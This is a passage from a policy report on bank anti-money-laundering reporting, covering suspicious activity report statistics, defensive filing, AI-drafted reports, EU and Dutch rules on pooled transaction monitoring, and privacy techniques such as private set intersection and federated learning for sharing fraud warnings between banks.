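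The order has led to a rule, announced by the OCC (2026), that bars the regulators from pressing banks to close accounts because of customers' views, or solely because a lawful business is politically unpopular. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is also acting against the banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

None of this changes the cost of a money-laundering review, so it offers little to a migrant whose transfers home keep triggering reviews. Its effect on the number of closures is also unknown. The OCC could help to establish that effect by publishing a breakdown of the nearly 100,000 consumer complaints it said it was reviewing (OCC, 2025), showing how many concerned political views, how many concerned crime checks and how many customers got their accounts back.

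## Reporting customers to the authorities

A bank that suspects a customer of crime generally has to tell the state, whether or not it closes the account. American banks have reported large cash transactions since the 1970s and suspicious ones, in roughly the present form, since 1996. AML reporting is therefore the longest-running test of having private firms monitor everyone for the state. The results matter for fraud policy because FATF wants countries to use the same system against fraud.

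### From alert to police database

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes the usual route through a large bank. Redhead, who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, interviewed 63 specialists for the study.

1. Software compares transactions with patterns that investigators associate with money laundering, and raises an alert for each match.
2. A junior analyst, often a recent graduate in an offshore office, dismisses the alert or passes it on.
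3. A specialist, perhaps a former police officer, studies the customer's records and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report.
4. The national financial intelligence unit stores the report and passes some reports to the police.

Analysts dismiss 70% to 95% of alerts as false and turn 2% to 10% into reports, or 20 to 100 of every 1,000 alerts. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that about 10% of reports were likely to be of immediate use to investigators, which would mean 2 to 10 useful reports per 1,000 alerts. Former senior police officers put the share at 1% to 2%, which would mean two at most. These are estimates from interviews and industry surveys, because few agencies record what happens to a report.

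The share of alerts that become reports measures how often analysts agree with the software, not how often its alerts are correct. A bank learns whether a fraud alert was correct when the victim phones, but it gets no such confirmation of money laundering. Banks therefore cannot apply the precision formula to money-laundering alerts, because they do not know how many customers launder money or how many launderers they miss.

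Alerts raised by branch and office staff are much more likely to become reports. Several of Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% do, and some police officers and regulators found those reports more valuable because they contained more detail. The comparison is biased in favour of staff, who refer only cases that already look odd to them, but it suggests that knowing the customer still has some value.

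American banks also file a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if the bank suspects nothing. The Treasury set that limit in 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's auditor.

### Why banks report too much

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes "defensive" filing in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. A bank reports a customer whenever it cannot fully verify that a flagged payment was legitimate, because the report protects the bank from regulators even if it is useless to the police. Banks also keep unproductive detection rules running so that a new system never misses a case the old one reported. The group has an interest in cheaper compliance,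 but Redhead's interviewees describe the same behaviour.

Regulators heavily penalise firms that fail to monitor and report their customers. Redhead cites an analysis in which such failures accounted for 22% of regulatory fines in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific between 2015 and 2020. The *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit, records more than $1.3 billion in penalties. Nearly all of that sum came from TD Bank, which had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years. The bank's neglect was real, but the penalty also gives compliance officers elsewhere a strong reason to file more reports.

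Banks can have a strong financial incentive to report customers who are probably innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that a report costs $150 in staff time, and that failing to report a real launderer carries a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, an expected cost of $10,000. The bank then saves money by reporting any customer with more than a 1.5% chance of being a launderer, though about 66 of every 67 customers just above that threshold would be innocent. Those customers have little recourse, because American law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports.

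#### Secrecy

Customers rarely complain about reports because they don't know about them. American law forbids banks from telling anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, and in Britain an employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years. Even within a bank, American guidance prohibits sharing reports with staff abroad except in limited circumstances, such as with a foreign head office, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*.

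Secrecy is justified because a launderer who hears of a report will move the money. But it also prevents the customer, who is best able to correct a mistake, from doing so. A shopkeeper could explain a run of cash deposits in one phone call, but if she doesn't know about the report, the suspicion stays in a police database unexplained. If her bank files several reports and then closes her account, it can't tell her why.

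The justification for secrecy weakens with time. An investigation may need secrecy for months, but keeping a report secret protects no investigation if no one has acted on it after five years. EU law on police data offers a partial remedy by letting people whom the police refuse access to their file ask the data-protection authority to check it for them. A financial intelligence unit could let an independent body check its reports in the same way, and correct or delete those that turn out to be wrong.

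British practice limits how long secrecy lasts in one kind of case. A firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against a money-laundering charge before it proceeds. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal extends the hold. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the average decision time at 2.8 days and the money denied to suspects through these requests at a record £382.6 million in 2024–25. British firms filed 866,616 reports of all kinds that year. The requests for a defence have unusually clear results because each goes to an official for a decision by a fixed date.

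### Do the reports catch criminals?

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025. The most quoted figures on the reports' usefulness each measure something different. They come from GAO, from IRS criminal investigators in *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), and from a letter by Republican chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026).

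| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% of cash reports | Reports filed in 2014–2023 that police opened through FinCEN's portal in those years (GAO) | Use of agencies' own copies of the data; intelligence agencies |
| Under 3% of cash reports | The same reports, opened in 2023 alone through the portal or agencies' own systems (GAO) | Use in any other year |
| 4% of suspicious activity reports | Reports that led police to contact the bank, from a 2018 study by a banking lobby group (House Financial Services Committee) | Police use that involved no call to the bank |
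| 11.7% of new tax-agency investigations | Investigations that a report started (IRS) | Every other agency; reports that helped later |
| 88.6% of new tax-agency investigations | Investigations whose main subject appeared in at least one report (IRS) | Whether the report made any difference |

The committee's letter overstates GAO's finding when it says that police accessed only 5.4% of cash reports. That figure does not cover searches run through agencies' own systems, which accounted for 96% of authorised users' 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. The share of cash reports that anyone has ever opened is therefore unknown. It is probably higher than 5.4%, but even if it were several times higher, most reports would never have been opened.

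#### The defence

Investigators say the reports help them constantly. The IRS team checked the data in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whom FinCEN describes as tied to reports, and 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to one. About 1,400 users answered FinCEN's survey. Of these, 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86% had used it in opening a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit the survey's value. The users also don't pay for the reports or appear in them.

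Defenders can also point out that a report may become useful years later, when a second bank reports the same person. The table's figures also exclude deterrence. If criminals avoid banks because banks report them, the system prevents crimes that its statistics don't include. That is plausible, since criminals pay others to move their money, but nobody has measured it, and the same argument would support almost any level of monitoring.

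#### The critics

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, compares the total number of reports in fiscal 2025 with the number of tax investigations he estimates they started. He concludes that Congress should end the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the reports. The two numbers in his title aren't comparable, because hundreds of agencies use the reports and the 275 covers only one of them. The 275 also leaves out investigations that began with a cash report. Of the 2,631 new tax investigations that Anthony estimates, reports of every kind started about 308.

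He also misreads the IRS percentages. Reports of all kinds started 11.7% of new tax investigations, and cash reports accounted for 9.2% of that total, so they started only about 1% of new tax investigations. He instead gives 11.7% as the share started by suspicious activity reports and 9.2% as the share started by cash reports. The correct figure for cash reports is much better evidence for his case.

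Other critics point to how little criminal money authorities recover. Redhead cites a 2011 United Nations estimate of less than 1%. That is a poor result after decades of monitoring, but the figure reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, and it can't show how much more money criminals would launder if banks reported nothing.

#### Why both sides have true numbers

Defenders of reporting cite the share of investigations that involve a report, while critics cite the share of reports that lead to an investigation. If 88.6% of 2,631 tax investigations each drew on ten reports, they would have used about 23,000 reports, or 0.08% of the 28.7 million filed. Reports would then have contributed to most of the investigations, even though nearly all of them were about people the tax agency never investigated.

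Neither percentage shows whether the system is necessary. The 88.6% would mean more if few similar people had a report against them, but wealthy people and cash businesses attract reports whether or not they break the law. The IRS could test the figure by checking how many owners of similar-sized businesses appear in the database even though it has never investigated them.

Police can already use a milder method to learn about a known suspect. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, if they have credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism, they can have FinCEN ask banks whether they hold that person's accounts. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 people went to nearly 14,000 institutions and produced 64,259 positive answers. The banks did not hand over other customers' records. Anthony would go further and require a warrant. In testimony to Congress, Anthony (2026)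 cited a Cato survey which found that 83% of Americans favour requiring one for access to financial records.

Targeted requests could replace much of the help that reports give to existing investigations, although some old records would be gone by the time police asked. They could not replace the reports that start an investigation, because police can't ask about someone they have never heard of. The 11.7% is therefore a better measure than the 88.6% of what only mass reporting can do.

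FinCEN's clearest result against fraud also comes from targeted work. When someone reports a recent theft, its Rapid Response Program asks foreign counterparts to stop the money. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals worth $362.6 million. Its partners froze half of that sum, and $95.5 million had gone back to victims. Suspicious activity reports may help trace such money, but most arrive far too late to stop a transfer that leaves a mule account within minutes.

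### How the purposes spread

The statute allows agencies to use the reports for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and for intelligence work against terrorism. By fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search them. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that in 2019 about 14,000 people outside FinCEN could search the reports directly. FinCEN had also given full copies of the database to 11 agencies, which had given access to about 35,000 more people.

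The auditors found no record of why FinCEN had begun to hand out full copies, or of its reviews of agencies' requests for them. FinCEN had never checked whether the agencies still needed the copies, and the public notice meant to explain how the government uses the data did not mention them. FinCEN accepted the auditors' recommendations and said that it now reassesses each agency's need every five years. In the European Union, the passenger-data ruling would make such an undocumented decision hard to defend, because a state cannot show that sharing a database was necessary if it cannot explain why it did so.

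Immigration enforcement has become one use of banks' reports on their customers. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity* announced 18 warning signs of schemes to employ people who lack permission to work. It suggested that banks consider whether a customer's use of an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number is a risk factor. The IRS issues these numbers to people who must pay tax but can't get a Social Security number, some of whom live in the country lawfully. The Treasury also encouraged banks to send tips about employers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

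The advisory concerns payroll fraud and identity theft, and tells banks to weigh the tax number with other evidence. But Hussein and Sweet (2026), in *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags'*, report that the advisory and a presidential order in May discourage people without legal status from using the financial system. The White House had considered making banks collect citizenship information from every customer, but dropped the idea after the banks lobbied against it. A migrant who fears her bank is unlikely to tell it that a scammer has emptied her account, so this use of the reports can undermine their use against fraud.

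Other uses have grown in similar ways:

- From September 2025, money-transfer shops in parts of California and Texas had to report cash transfers from $1,000, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. The original order had set the limit at $200.
- Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026) describes 67,540 reports filed over three years, 97% of them by money-transfer and similar businesses. In 59% of those businesses' reports, a reason for filing was that they could not verify the relationship between sender and recipient, which would also be true of many cousins.
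- Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists FinCEN initiatives in Minnesota against fraud in government benefits.

Governments can also limit what they use data for. The International Business Times' *ICE Agents Lose Access to Database Tracking Immigrants' Wire Transfers* reports that ICE's deportation division lost access to a separate archive of hundreds of millions of transfers. Civil-liberties groups had long feared that the division would use it. The archive began with a 2014 legal settlement with Western Union, more than a decade before the division lost access, and Arizona's attorney general said nobody had ever intended it for immigration purposes.

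### The American reforms of 2026

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to change the incentive that produces defensive filing. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up an AML programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first (FinCEN, 2026). In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a fine from 1% to 0.1% would raise the bank's reporting threshold from 1.5% to 15%. Fewer innocent people would then enter the database, but banks would miss more launderers. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate in late October over whether the rule would make supervision smarter or weaker. The rule was still a proposal then, and would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalised it.

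The proposal does not change the dollar limits. GAO calculated that a cash limit adjusted for inflation would have cut cash reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. GAO still lists as open its four recommendations, which include reducing the number of unused reports. H.R. 1799, which the House committee has advanced, would raise the limits for both cash and suspicious activity reports and link them to inflation. A Senate text on congress.wiki would double the usual limit for suspicious activity reports to $10,000. FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might act itself (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

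The IRS data suggest that its investigators would lose few cases if the limit for cash reports were higher. Cash reports start about 1% of new tax investigations, and in roughly 70% of the investigations based solely on a cash report, the main subject had a report below $20,000. Doubling the limit to $20,000 might therefore lose the IRS around 20 cases a year, although other agencies would lose some too. Raising the limit for suspicious activity reports is riskier for fraud victims, because scammers often move money in small sums and a mule account may never handle $10,000 in one suspicious pattern.

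According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also suggested tying higher reporting limits to how long a bank has known its customer. This is sensible for cash reports, because it would spare many long-established shops from them. If it were applied to reports of suspicious activity, young people and recent arrivals would face the closest scrutiny, while a student who had held her account for years could rent it out with less risk of being reported.

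Smaller changes are already in force. Particle News' *Washington Moves to Pare Back Low-Value BSA Reporting* summarises guidance from October 2025, in which regulators told banks that a transaction is not suspicious just because it is close to $10,000, and that they do not have to document a decision not to report. The second point matters because a bank that must write a memo whenever it decides not to report has little reason not to report. In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a plan to lower the threshold at which firms must keep records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

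### Reports written by AI

Banks now use AI to write reports as well as to find suspicious payments. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes AI agents that draft the narrative, where the bank explains its suspicion, for a human analyst to check. Its developers want to speed up investigations without lowering quality.

Faster drafting will increase the number of reports unless something else changes. If AI cuts the cost of a report from $150 to $15, the bank in the earlier example gains by reporting anyone with at least a 0.15% chance of being a launderer, or about 1 in 670. *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026) predicts a large increase in reports.

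Rapid growth in reporting has not yet reached the United States, where suspicious activity reports rose from 4.7 million to 4.8 million in the latest year. According to Butler, the official count leaves out continuing and amended reports, which would add about 20%. Growth is much faster in some smaller countries. Swiss reports rose 40% in 2025 to 21,087, and PwC Switzerland's *The rising tide of suspicious activity reports* lists AI tools and regulatory pressure among several causes. Reports in Lithuania grew to 102,000, and the FCIS, the country's financial-crime service, attributes much of the growth to automated monitoring and AI. It assigned 21,295 reports to analysts in 2025, about twice as many as the year before.

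More suspicious activity reports do not bring a matching increase in police work. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus-based cross-border firms drive surge in suspicious activity filings, says Mokas* (2026) reports that filings in Cyprus rose more than sixfold in a year, from 3,870 to over 24,000. The number of times the intelligence unit passed information to other authorities rose by about 70%, to 572. The headline attributes the surge to cross-border firms, not AI, but the figures show how a small unit's referrals can lag behind a jump in filings.

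Australia has begun to introduce the missing penalty for useless reports. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it* reports that officials from Austrac, the country's financial intelligence unit, urged several banks to use AI more carefully and privately reprimanded one major bank. Austrac could make the penalty more predictable by grading a random sample of each bank's reports and publishing the results. Banks would also learn which reports helped, which Redhead found they are seldom told. FinCEN's proposal would also reward the use of AI, but according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, the reward depends on demonstrable results. That is the better test, provided regulators don't count the number of reports as a result.

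AI will also change what happens to unread reports. Until now, a forgotten cash report did little harm to the person it named, because no official had time to look at it. American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight* describes FinCEN using high-performance computing to search more than a million old cash reports and 87,000 suspicious activity reports for enforcement leads. Such searches may make old reports useful, but they also mean that an innocent person's $11,000 deposit can attract suspicion years later, under priorities that didn't exist when the bank reported it. A reporting system for fraud should therefore delete reports that have led to nothing after a fixed period, and require new approval before anyone searches the rest for a new purpose.

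## Sharing warnings between banks, phone companies and platforms

A suspicious activity report goes to the state, and the other banks that handle the same money learn nothing from it. Firms that warn each other directly can act while the money can still be recovered, but one firm's mistake about a customer can then spread to all the others.

Suppose the £2,000 from the investment scam arrives in a mule account at 10:00, along with £2,000 from each of three other victims. At 10:02 the mule sends £4,000 to each of two accounts at different banks, and by 10:05 the owners of those accounts have bought cryptocurrency. Each victim's bank has seen one payment to a new payee. The two banks that received the mule's transfers have each seen a £4,000 deposit, which could be payment for a used car. The mule's bank has seen all six payments, but it doesn't know that the senders are victims or that the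 money was then used to buy cryptocurrency.

### Three ways to share

A bank can ask another firm about one person it already suspects. Firms can also keep a shared list of suspects, or pool everyone's transactions and search them for patterns. The table compares these methods in an imaginary country where ten banks serve 10 million customers, 10,000 of whom are money mules.

| Method | Assumed use in a year | Innocent people exposed | Who learns about them |
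|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 5,000 requests, a quarter of them about real mules | 3,750 | One other bank each |
| Shared list | 6,000 names, 90% of them correct | 600 | All ten banks |
| Common pool | Every payment | 9.99 million | Whoever runs the pool |

The list exposes the fewest innocent people but does each of them the most harm, because it presents them to every bank as suspected criminals. The pool exposes nearly everyone, though most of them will never notice. A comparison should therefore consider how much each person is harmed as well as how many are exposed.

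### Asking about one suspect

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial firms that register with FinCEN exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits over what they share. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN counted more than 7,200 registered firms, about 1,690 of which mentioned the scheme in a suspicious activity report. More than 65,480 reports mentioned it, about 1.4% of the 4.8 million filed.

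That count misses exchanges that end without a report, which may be the most useful ones. For example, if a customer receives £80,000 and the sending bank explains that she has sold a house, her own bank may not file a report. The count also doesn't show how often the information helped when a bank did file one.

Even a request reveals to the second bank that the first suspects its customer. If the second bank has no concerns of its own, it should answer, delete the request and leave her risk score unchanged.

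Singapore's COSMIC platform, which the country's central bank launched with six large banks in April 2024, ties the amount of sharing to the strength of the evidence. A bank can ask about a customer only if the customer shows enough warning signs to meet a set threshold. It needs stronger evidence to volunteer information, and stronger evidence still to put the customer on a watchlist that the other banks can see. Banks must also make their own assessment and let the customer explain before they end the relationship. This is a good model for limiting how much customer information is exposed, but COSMIC concentrates on shell companies, trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation, and was not designed to find individuals such as students who rent out their accounts.

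### Shared lists and fraud markers

Britain's National Fraud Database covers such students. It is run by Cifas, a non-profit organisation whose members include banks, lenders and phone companies. A member can file a record called a fraud marker on someone when it has enough evidence to report them to the police. The marker normally lasts six years, and other members see it when the person applies to them.

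Suppose a student sells his laptop to a stranger who pays with stolen money. His bank decides that he is a mule, closes his account and files a marker. He may not hear about the marker until other banks turn him down, and it can also stop him from getting a phone contract or a mortgage. He can complain to the bank, then to Cifas or the financial ombudsman, who can order the bank to remove the marker. Cifas members should not refuse anyone because of a marker alone, but a bank has little reason to look further if investigating a small account would lose it money.

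A marker therefore needs far better evidence than a hold on a payment does. If a correct marker prevents £5,000 of fraud and a wrong one costs its victim £20,000 over six years, the threshold formula requires at least an 80% chance that the person is guilty. Payment alerts in the earlier examples were right at most a quarter of the time, so a bank should never turn alerts into markers without investigating them.

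The benefits of wider sharing are harder to see. UK Finance reports that its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 per record. It also reports that firms disrupted 12,438 money mules, but not how many of them the shared records helped to find. The savings figure may leave out fraud that the warnings prevented later.

#### Warnings about things instead of people

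Firms can share some of the most useful warnings without naming anyone. UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2.77 million stolen card numbers to the issuing banks, which could then protect the cards. Sharing a fake website's address or the account behind a scam advert has little effect on innocent people. British firms also share a list of registered investment firms and government agencies, which helps to expose impostors without a list of suspects.

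Phone companies and platforms are especially well placed to share such warnings because they carry the adverts, texts and calls that fraudsters use. The British government and industry are setting up an Online Crime Centre to exchange data between sectors on a larger scale. Its effect on privacy will depend largely on whether firms send it web addresses or information about people.

Data about one customer's call is more sensitive. Dutch banks want a law that would let them learn whether a customer is on the phone while paying, as some British banks already can. *Toekomstbestendige sector*, a review by the Dutch banking association NVB, reports that victims are on a call during 75% of fraudulent transfers. The figure comes from a discussion of criminals who pose as bank staff, so it is weak evidence about investment scams.

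Even a warning meant to protect someone labels them as vulnerable. In 2025 British police sent payment firms 741 notices about customers whose vulnerability might expose them to fraud. A bank can use such a notice to slow a dangerous payment but could also use it to refuse a loan, so the notice should go only to the fraud team.

### The Dutch attempt to pool payments

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), a joint company to search their combined payments for money laundering. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that the country's financial intelligence unit, central bank and ministries supported it. TMNL replaced customers' identities with codes and monitored only corporate clients, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende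 witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*.

A government bill of October 2022 would have let banks pool the payments of all their customers, except private individuals' payments under €100. That exemption would have covered most grocery shopping, but not rent or large medical bills and church donations.

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told parliament that the bill would create mass surveillance by private firms. It compared the plan to frisking every payment, although only a small percentage of payments have any link to money laundering. It also made three more specific objections:

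- Customers whom every bank rated as high-risk would become "unbankable", and their only remedy would be a slow and expensive lawsuit.
- Governments might later use the pool for other purposes.
- The bill's explanatory notes did not address the risk of discrimination by race, ethnicity or religion.

The argument that few payments are criminal is not enough by itself, because the passenger-data ruling allowed some general screening for rare crimes. But the ruling also required ways to challenge mistakes, so the lack of a remedy was the authority's strongest point. The bill's ban on automated decisions would not have helped someone whom several banks rejected because of the same false match. Nor would the fact that each bank already monitored all its customers, though supporters could cite both points in reply.

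In June 2024, before parliament had voted on the bill, the Dutch government removed joint monitoring from it. Tweede Kamer's *Nota van wijziging* (2024) explains that the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation left little or no room for national rules. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2024), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch lower house, describes the negotiations over the regulation. The European Parliament wanted one rule for all countries, and the European Commission feared that firms would move to whichever state allowed the most sharing. Only the Netherlands insisted on leaving the choice to each state.

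The banks then decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024). *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (The Paypers, 2024) describes the same decision as a halt while TMNL redesigned its work. The banks said the project had shown substantial potential, which is thin evidence after four years for a measure that would have covered nearly every bank customer in the country.

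### What EU law will allow

Article 75 of the regulation permits firms to share customer data in partnerships. A Dutch government comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, shows how this provision differs from the abandoned bill.

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Any firm in the EU with anti-money-laundering duties; public bodies |
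| Whose data | All customers, except private payments under €100 | Higher-risk customers, and those whose risk is still unclear |
| What data | Transactions | Customer information, transactions, company owners and suspicious transactions |
| Check before it starts | None by a supervisor | Supervisors verify the safeguards, with the data-protection authority where appropriate |
| Use of results | Each bank makes its own assessment | The same, and no firm may rely on the shared information alone |

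The EU rule covers far fewer people but allows firms to share more about each of them. It also requires human involvement whenever firms use AI, and firms need the financial intelligence unit's consent before they share information about a suspicious transaction.

A pool is meant to find launderers who look ordinary at every bank, so limiting sharing to higher-risk customers removes much of the reason for having one. The limit also gives firms a reason to rate more customers as high-risk, or to keep their status "unclear", so that they can share more. Supervisors should watch how many customers are in those groups. The regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the Dutch central bank's *European AML/CFT framework*. The NVB has asked the government to let firms start sharing earlier, possibly in a supervised trial.

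To prevent fraud, the European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation would have let a bank share a payee's account number with other payment firms once at least two of the bank's customers had reported a fraudulent transfer to that account. Requiring two reports would have reduced the risk from a single mistaken or malicious complaint. But victims often take a day or more to complain, so the second report would usually come too late to recover the money, though it could stop criminals from using the account again.

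The version that negotiators later agreed goes further and requires payment firms to exchange information about fraud. In late 2026 it still needed another vote in Parliament, and a transition period will follow.

### Matching suspects without exchanging lists

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two banks find the people on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. If Bank A suspects Ann and Ben, and Bank B suspects Ben and Cat, the banks can find that they both suspect Ben without Bank A revealing Ann or Bank B revealing Cat.

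1. Both banks use the same public formula to turn each person's identity number into another number. Ann becomes 2, Ben becomes 3 and Cat becomes 5.
2. Each bank chooses a secret power. Bank A chooses 2 and Bank B chooses 3.
3. Bank A squares its numbers and sends the results, 4 for Ann and 9 for Ben.
4. Bank B cubes those and returns them in the same order, as 64 and 729. It also cubes its own numbers and sends 27 for Ben and 125 for Cat.
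5. Bank A squares Bank B's numbers and gets 729 and 15,625.
6. The number 729 is in both sets. Bank A knows that it belongs to Ben, because his was the second number it sent.

The method works because squaring and then cubing a number gives the same result as cubing and then squaring it. In this example, Bank B could easily guess that 9 is 3 squared. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, which makes it infeasible to work backwards.

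Bank A learns that Ben is on both lists and that Bank B has one other suspect, but not that the other suspect is Cat. Bank B learns only how many suspects Bank A has, unless Bank A tells it about the match. Scrambling the identity numbers without raising them to secret powers would be much weaker, because the other bank could scramble every possible identity number and compare the results with the list it received.

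Comparing lists can still leak some information. A dishonest bank could add a journalist or a business rival to its list to find out whether the other bank suspects them, so an auditor should check that every name has a case file. Information also leaks if Bank B enters all its customers instead of only its suspects, because Bank A then learns which of its own suspects have accounts there, including the innocent ones.

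### Training a model together

Federated learning trains one model on several banks' data without moving the payment records. The model learns patterns common to the banks, but it cannot show one bank that another also suspects the same customer.

Suppose the model has a single weight, applied to money that leaves an account within an hour of arriving. A coordinator sends both banks a starting weight of 1. Bank A, with 3 million customers, trains the model on its own records and gets 2. Bank B, with 1 million customers, gets 4. The coordinator averages the two weights in proportion to each bank's customers, (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5, and sends 2.5 back for another round. Each bank uses the finished model on its own customers.

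An attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the original personal records from the updates. A technique called secure aggregation hides each bank's update from the coordinator. The banks agree on a random number, say 50, which Bank A adds to its contribution of 6 and Bank B subtracts from its contribution of 4. The coordinator receives 56 and −46, which still add up to 10. With only two banks, however, Bank B can subtract its own 4 from the total and recover Bank A's 6, so the protection is useful only when many banks take part.

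### What the Aurora and Hertha experiments found

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has tested these ideas on synthetic records of invented customers. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated cross-border money laundering. According to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered 29 institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts.

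| Method in Aurora | Launderers found | Fall in false positives, compared with one bank's fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| One bank, machine learning | More than 50% | About 40% |
| Federated learning between banks | Between 60% and 70% | 40% |
| National pool of protected data | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| Cross-border pool of protected data | About 75% | 80% |

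The headline result, that sharing found three times as many launderers, comes from comparing the cross-border pool with one bank's fixed rules. A bank could achieve much of that gain by improving its own model, without sharing data. Pooling had a clearer effect on false positives. For every 1,000 false positives under the fixed rules, a better model inside one bank would leave about 600 and the cross-border pool about 200. Federated learning, which kept payments inside each bank, also left 600, so it spared innocent customers no more than the better model did.

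The project team wanted to protect the pooled data with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, but the encrypted payments were too large to process. The team therefore encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that encrypted records are not anonymous, because anyone with the key can link them back to a person.

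*Project Hertha*, a joint study by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested a less intrusive way of pooling data. A payment system already processes transfers between banks, so its operator could score accounts without collecting new data. In the experiment, the operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account. The synthetic data covered 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments, and included 2,000 laundering schemes designed with expert advice.

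Banks working alone found 44% of the criminal accounts, and the payment system alone found 39%. When banks added the system's score to their own models, they found 49%. The gain was larger for types of scheme that were not in the training data, where detection rose from 33% to 41%.

Every method flagged 1% of accounts, roughly the share that were criminal. About 56 of every 100 flags were wrong when banks worked alone, and about 51 when they used the payment system's score. If only 1 in 1,000 accounts were criminal and the models performed just as well, using the score would raise the share of correct flags from about 7% to 9%. This is a small improvement, and more than nine in ten flagged customers would still be innocent.

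Besides the payments, the operator would also need banks to report which flagged customers they had confirmed as criminals, because models trained without known cases found only 6% of criminal accounts. A system that starts with anonymous-looking codes would gradually build up a record of suspicion about the customers behind those codes.

Both projects measured performance on data that correctly labelled every criminal. No real bank has such data, so their results support a trial with real payments but not a permanent system.

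### Does privacy technology settle the matter?

These techniques answer one serious objection to sharing. If two banks can find Ben without revealing Ann and Cat, they no longer need to exchange full lists, and a proportionality test should rule out doing so. Companies and officials sometimes go further and present the techniques as a way to get the benefits of sharing without any loss of privacy.

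Encryption protects people who are not flagged, but it doesn't protect someone a bank has flagged by mistake, because the matching is designed to reveal flagged people.

Whether a match between two banks' lists is good evidence depends on how the banks made their mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people have accounts at both banks and 100 of them are money mules. Each bank lists 60% of the mules and 0.54% of the innocent customers, so each list contains 60 mules and about 540 innocent people.

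| People on both lists | Mules | Innocent people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banks' mistakes are unrelated | 36 | 3 | 92% |
| Half of the innocent people on one list are also on the other | 36 | 270 | 12% |

A match between two banks' lists is strong evidence of fraud if the banks' mistakes are unrelated, but it adds almost nothing to a single list's 10% if both banks use similar software that tends to flag people who send money abroad. The banks couldn't tell these cases apart from the matches alone, even with cryptography that works perfectly. They should therefore investigate a sample of matches before they act on the rest.

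The mistake becomes worse if Bank B lists Ben because of a warning from Bank A. Bank A may then see Bank B's listing and treat it as confirmation of its own suspicion. Each warning should name the firm that made the original finding, and a firm that receives one should not pass it on as its own.

Keeping the exchange secret also makes wrong warnings harder to correct. If Bank A clears Ben, it has to tell every firm that received his name, which it can do only if someone logged those firms. Without a log, the system reveals less about Ben, but he has to find each firm himself.

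## Buying identity data from data brokers

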